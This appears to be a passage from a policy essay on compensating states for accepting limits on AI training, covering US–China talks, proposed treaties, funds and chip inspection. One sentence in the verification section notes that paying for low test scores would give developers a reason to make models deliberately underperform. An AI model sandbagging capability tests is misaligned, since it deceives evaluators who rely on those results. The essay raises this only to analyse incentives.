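The state also gives up the option of doing large training runs in the future, which is harder to price. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) discusses the fear that poorer countries will come to depend on AI systems that richer ones control. A permanent ban on large training runs would confirm that fear, even for a country with very little chance of building a leading system. Limits that expire after, say, ten years unless members renew them would be easier to accept.

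### States with chips, data centres or smaller developers

The second group has more to offer in return for payment. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States has had to work with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to restrict China's access to advanced chips. If one of these governments refused to cooperate, it could supply many countries outside an agreement.

Accountants could estimate what a chipmaker would lose by giving up customers outside the agreement. In an invented example, a company makes $600 million a year in profit by selling $2 billion of chips to outsiders. If members of the agreement bought two-thirds of those chips instead, the loss would fall to $200 million. A country's own AI developer is harder to value, for the same reasons that any company trailing the leader is. Its government may also want it for reasons that wouldn't matter to an investor,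 such as not having to rely on an American company during a war.

Payers may prefer to offer goods instead of cash, but some goods make racing more likely. Dennis and colleagues describe work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, who found that sharing AI technology can draw a trailing state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Suppose the prize is worth 100, racing costs 8 and the state has a 5 per cent chance of winning. It stays out, because it would lose 3 on average by racing. If the leader gives it technology that doubles its chance, it would gain 2 on average, so it enters. If the leader instead promises it 5 from the eventual profits if it stays out, the state does better by accepting.

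The state then has to trust the leader's promise. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around shared benefits could end up more vulnerable if the provider withdraws them. American policy in November 2026 gave such countries mixed signals. On 15 November the United States signed a declaration with nine partners, including India, Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The declaration covers protecting sensitive technology and securing supply chains, not capping AI training, but it shows that these governments value being inside an American-led group. Five days later, President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. If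 he carried that out, the United States could no longer offer its partners American-built data centres, one of the things they most want.

### What would China want?

No cash payment is likely to persuade China to stop developing AI while the United States continues. China would be giving up military power as well as income. It would also face the same commitment problem as nuclear states, because once it had fallen behind, it could do little if the payments stopped.

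American restraint could be worth more to China than American money. In another invented example, stopping alone would cost China 100 and reduce the danger to it by an amount worth 20, so it would need a payment of 80. If the United States stopped as well, China's cost might drop to 30 because it would no longer be falling behind, and the reduction in danger might be worth 40. China would then gain 10 without any payment.

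But the United States may then lose the most. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. They think the danger justifies this loss, but a president who doubts the danger would see only the loss.

Advanced chips are an obvious offer for the United States to make, but China would also need them to break a cap on training. They might be acceptable in data centres that inspectors could monitor. In mid-November 2026, however, the Commerce Department instead tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the best chip China could buy under licence was the H200, from Nvidia's second tier, and that China had ordered few of them while it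 built up its own industry.

China faces these controls whether or not it accepts limits, so they do not currently add to the penalty for refusing a safety agreement (t in the participation condition). They would give China a reason to join only if the United States offered to relax them in return. That offer will lose its value if China learns to make chips as good as the restricted ones.

### US–China talks in late 2026

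The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical, but the White House version uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Before the next round, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

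Trump and President Xi Jinping met there on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Chinese state media, reports that Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military action without human involvement. On 20 November Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details. A day earlier he had told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He may see no contradiction, since a deal between two governments is not a global rule, but his position leaves little room for a fund with many members.

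Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the day of the meeting that the two sides also still had to settle the details of the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, thought the September results might be close to the most that relations currently allowed. He noted that China is near enough to the leader to believe it can catch up.

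Neither government's September statement nor Bessent's descriptions of the November talks mentioned compensation for accepting AI limits, though officials may have raised it privately. A reporting channel costs very little, and neither side has yet promised anything that would require a large payment. Compensation would matter much more if the guardrails included a cap on training.

A side payment might also be a trade concession that nobody calls compensation. The same leaders are negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each other's goods and expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Either could offer a concession in return for an AI limit without creating a fund or publishing a price.

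### Proposals that tie benefits to limits

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes trade penalties as the main inducement. An international organization would certify countries that regulate AI to a common standard. Members would refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. These penalties could work well against a small importer but much less well against China, for the same reason that the ozone treaty's trade ban was weaker against countries with their own CFC factories. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods were made with AI.

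In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed this and other plans and proposed their own treaty. Developers who used more than a set amount of computing to train a model would have to accept audits of the model, their security and their management. A network of national AI safety institutes could order them to pause if the risk was unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues treat incentives as one of five processes that would support an agreement, alongside scientific consensus, common standards, auditing and verification.

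The plan by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. Members would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations by chips) and monitor runs above 10²². They would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. To attract other countries, the United States and China could offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that refused to join would get no advanced chips and might face sanctions, and members could take stronger action to disrupt a dangerous project.

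Dennis and colleagues give the fullest account of what leading states could offer. They describe three kinds of benefit: resources for building AI, such as computing power and staff training; access to finished AI systems; and money, which could include cash, company shares or a global development fund. They suggest that leading states could make these benefits conditional on joining safety agreements. They base this idea on the American "Atoms for Peace" programme, which promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons.

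Recipients might object to a condition that forbids them to develop competing models, because it could stop them from building an industry of their own. But a payer worried about dangerous AI may want that condition, at least for the most powerful models. An agreement could reduce the conflict by limiting only large general-purpose models, so that a country could still develop smaller systems for its hospitals, farms and languages.

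Under some of the plans that Scholefield and colleagues review, only a joint international laboratory could develop AI above a second threshold. This could be another inducement for a trailing state, which would give up its own programme but gain a share in one that might succeed. That share would make up for the loss better than cash would, although members would have to agree on who controlled the laboratory and who could use its results.

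### Funds for development alone

Other governments and organizations want to help poorer countries use and build AI without asking them to accept limits. In September 2024 UN members asked the Secretary-General to propose voluntary ways to finance this help, drawing on advice from his High-level Advisory Body on AI. His 2025 report outlined a Global Fund for AI, a forum to coordinate donors and a scheme to match countries with gifts such as computing time. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oxford study, still described these proposals as an outline in February 2026.

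Governments, foundations and companies started Current AI with $400 million for public datasets and open tools, and leaders at a summit in Kigali proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. Chinese President Xi Jinping has also proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of large developing countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

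| Proposal | Limit | Inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Certified national regulation | Trade restrictions on uncertified countries |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits above a threshold, with power to pause | Discussed as a supporting process |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban on training above 10²⁴ operations | Security and supervised access to AI, with no chips for outsiders |
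| Dennis and colleagues | Participation in safety agreements | Resources, access or money |
| UN Global Fund for AI | None | Money for AI development |
| Current AI | None | Datasets, tools and infrastructure |

Funding development first could make limits more expensive later. A country with a new national computing centre and a subsidized developer has more to give up, just as India and China did once they had invested in CFC factories. But most development projects are far from the frontier, and trained officials and engineers would make limits easier to enforce. The danger comes mainly from paying for large clusters of chips without agreeing how inspectors can check them.

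Velasco and colleagues compared nine international funds, including the Green Climate Fund and the vaccine alliance Gavi. They concluded that a fund needs independent reviewers, predictable money, simple measures of performance, plans written by the recipient country itself and strong protection against fraud. They suggest three- to five-year budgets, a reserve large enough for a year of payments and a limit of 20 per cent on any contributor's share of the votes. Projects would get money for about a year at first, and more if they made progress.

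The reserve would be especially useful for AI limits. A fund that spent $195 million a year on regulators would need to hold another $195 million in reserve, so that no country had to dismiss its inspectors because a donor paid late. The voting limit would be harder to apply, because Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to begin as the only members of the council governing the agreement they propose. One answer would be to let those two countries lead on the technical limits while a broader board spent the money.

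Velasco and colleagues call their lessons hypotheses because there is little evidence yet about AI funds. They did not include the Multilateral Fund among the nine, although it ties its money to national limits more closely than any of them. A fund could follow all five lessons, spend its money honestly and still do nothing to limit the most dangerous training.

### How inspectors could check a state's AI limits

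Payers could count chips more easily than they could judge whether an AI system was safe. A few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could track new ones from the factory. Finding chips already in use would take customs records, intelligence, data on electricity use and informants. Scher and colleagues would require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a monitored building. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models, which members could allow, or training new ones.

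The limit of 16 chips makes sense given how long a secret training run would take. The table assumes that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and that 16 chips cost about $500,000, the price Scher and colleagues give.

| Hidden chips | Approximate cost | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 5 years |
| 160 | $5 million | 6 months |
| 1,600 | $50 million | 18 days |

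A project with 16 chips is too slow to matter much, but 160 chips would fit in an ordinary office building and cost less than many houses in London or New York. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, two years later the same 160 chips could produce an equally capable system in about 20 days. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. A hidden run of this size would still be far smaller than the largest training runs, so inspectors are more likely to catch a project that could rival the leaders than to catch every breach of the rule.

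Research is much harder to observe. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and propose using interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers to find out what those people are doing. Governments would have to trust that a researcher in another country felt safe enough to report a secret state project, which is hard to count on in China and perhaps in a military laboratory anywhere.

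AI inspectors would also have no equivalent of the air measurements that exposed illegal CFC-11, because a small training run releases nothing that a monitoring station in another country could identify.

Paying for safety itself would be harder still. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that its tests cannot certify that a system is safe. They also describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous skills is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. If a fund paid for low scores on such tests, developers would also have a reason to make their models underperform. It would do better to pay for things that inspectors can count, such as registered chips and completed inspections.

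### The case for a fund

The argument for a fund is strongest for the first group of countries. On the figures above, funding regulators in 130 countries would cost about 1 per cent of the $20 billion needed to buy out the trailing company in the earlier example. The money would pay for work that has to be done anyway for limits to be effective, and many governments that need AI inspectors have none.

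A fund would also make the limits fairer. Countries that are already rich and have powerful AI would be asking others not to follow them. Xi has warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", and many governments that distrust China would agree. A chip ban on outsiders, like the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, would be easier to defend if members had first offered to cover the cost of joining.

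The fund could be useful without including every country. It could start with countries that import chips or might host foreign data centres, then expand as training became cheaper. The table shows how well a fund would meet the six conditions for each group.

| Condition | No frontier industry | Chips, data centres or smaller developers | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payer gains more than the recipient loses | Probably | Depends on the limit | Uncertain |
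| Outsiders can estimate a bounded cost | Yes, for regulators | Yes for lost sales, no for developers | No |
| Outsiders can observe compliance | Large clusters only | Large clusters and exports, but not research | Large clusters, if China admits inspectors |
| Money follows performance | Easy to arrange each year | Possible | Difficult once power has shifted |
| Staying outside is costly | Yes, if exporters refuse to sell chips | Less so for countries that make them | Not very |
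| Payment does not reward new harm | Probably, if it covers only regulators | Needs a cut-off date | Could invite repeated demands |

Even in the first group, costs stay bounded only if members agree on what they are limiting. The plans that Scholefield and colleagues review set their main threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. Members would also have to lower the threshold as methods improved. If efficiency tripled every year, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² after three years to prevent the same systems. A country that had accepted compensation for the first limit could fairly ask for more, as developing countries did when governments added HFCs to the ozone treaty.

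The last condition matters most for the second group. If payers offered money for every chip a country gave up, governments would have a reason to buy chips first. A cut-off date would help, as it did for refrigerant factories. Payers could also buy surplus chips at their market price, so that nobody could profit by acquiring them to resell. The United States bought Russia's weapons uranium on similar terms. American power stations used up that uranium, but the buyer of the chips could use them to train its own AI, so inspectors would have to monitor them after the sale too.

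### The case against

One objection to a fund is that nobody has invented a safe substitute for the most capable AI. A refrigerator without CFCs still keeps food cold, but a country that accepts a weaker AI system cannot do everything its rival can. The objection is serious for China and some of the second group, but weaker for countries that would only have used systems built by others, since they could keep using the ones that members considered safe.

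But access to those systems may not be worth much as a payment. Dennis and colleagues note that people in most countries could already use ChatGPT and its main competitors by January 2025. Giving a government access it could buy anyway is like counting a market-rate loan as aid. To influence a government's decision, payers would have to offer something harder to get, such as reserved computing power, large discounts or help defending hospitals and power grids against AI-assisted attacks. Such defensive help would often benefit the payers too, because cyberattacks spread across borders.

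Military uses create a harder problem. A government that thinks AI could decide a war will want to exempt its armed forces, and inspectors cannot easily tell a military training run from a civilian one without seeing secrets. Software is also easier to hide than North Korea's centrifuges were. The agreement between Trump and Xi on human involvement illustrates the problem. Each side gives up little by promising this, but neither has said how the other could check whether a person made the decision.

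Donors may also stop paying. Scher and colleagues think a halt in AI development might have to last for decades, while the Multilateral Fund's budgets cover three years at a time. Countries without a frontier industry would have particularly little leverage if the money stopped. A recipient of ozone money can respond by delaying its cuts, but a country with no large AI projects has no cuts to delay. It could close its inspection office, though chip exporters might then cut off its supplies. Donors could therefore save money for several years before they noticed any loss of safety.
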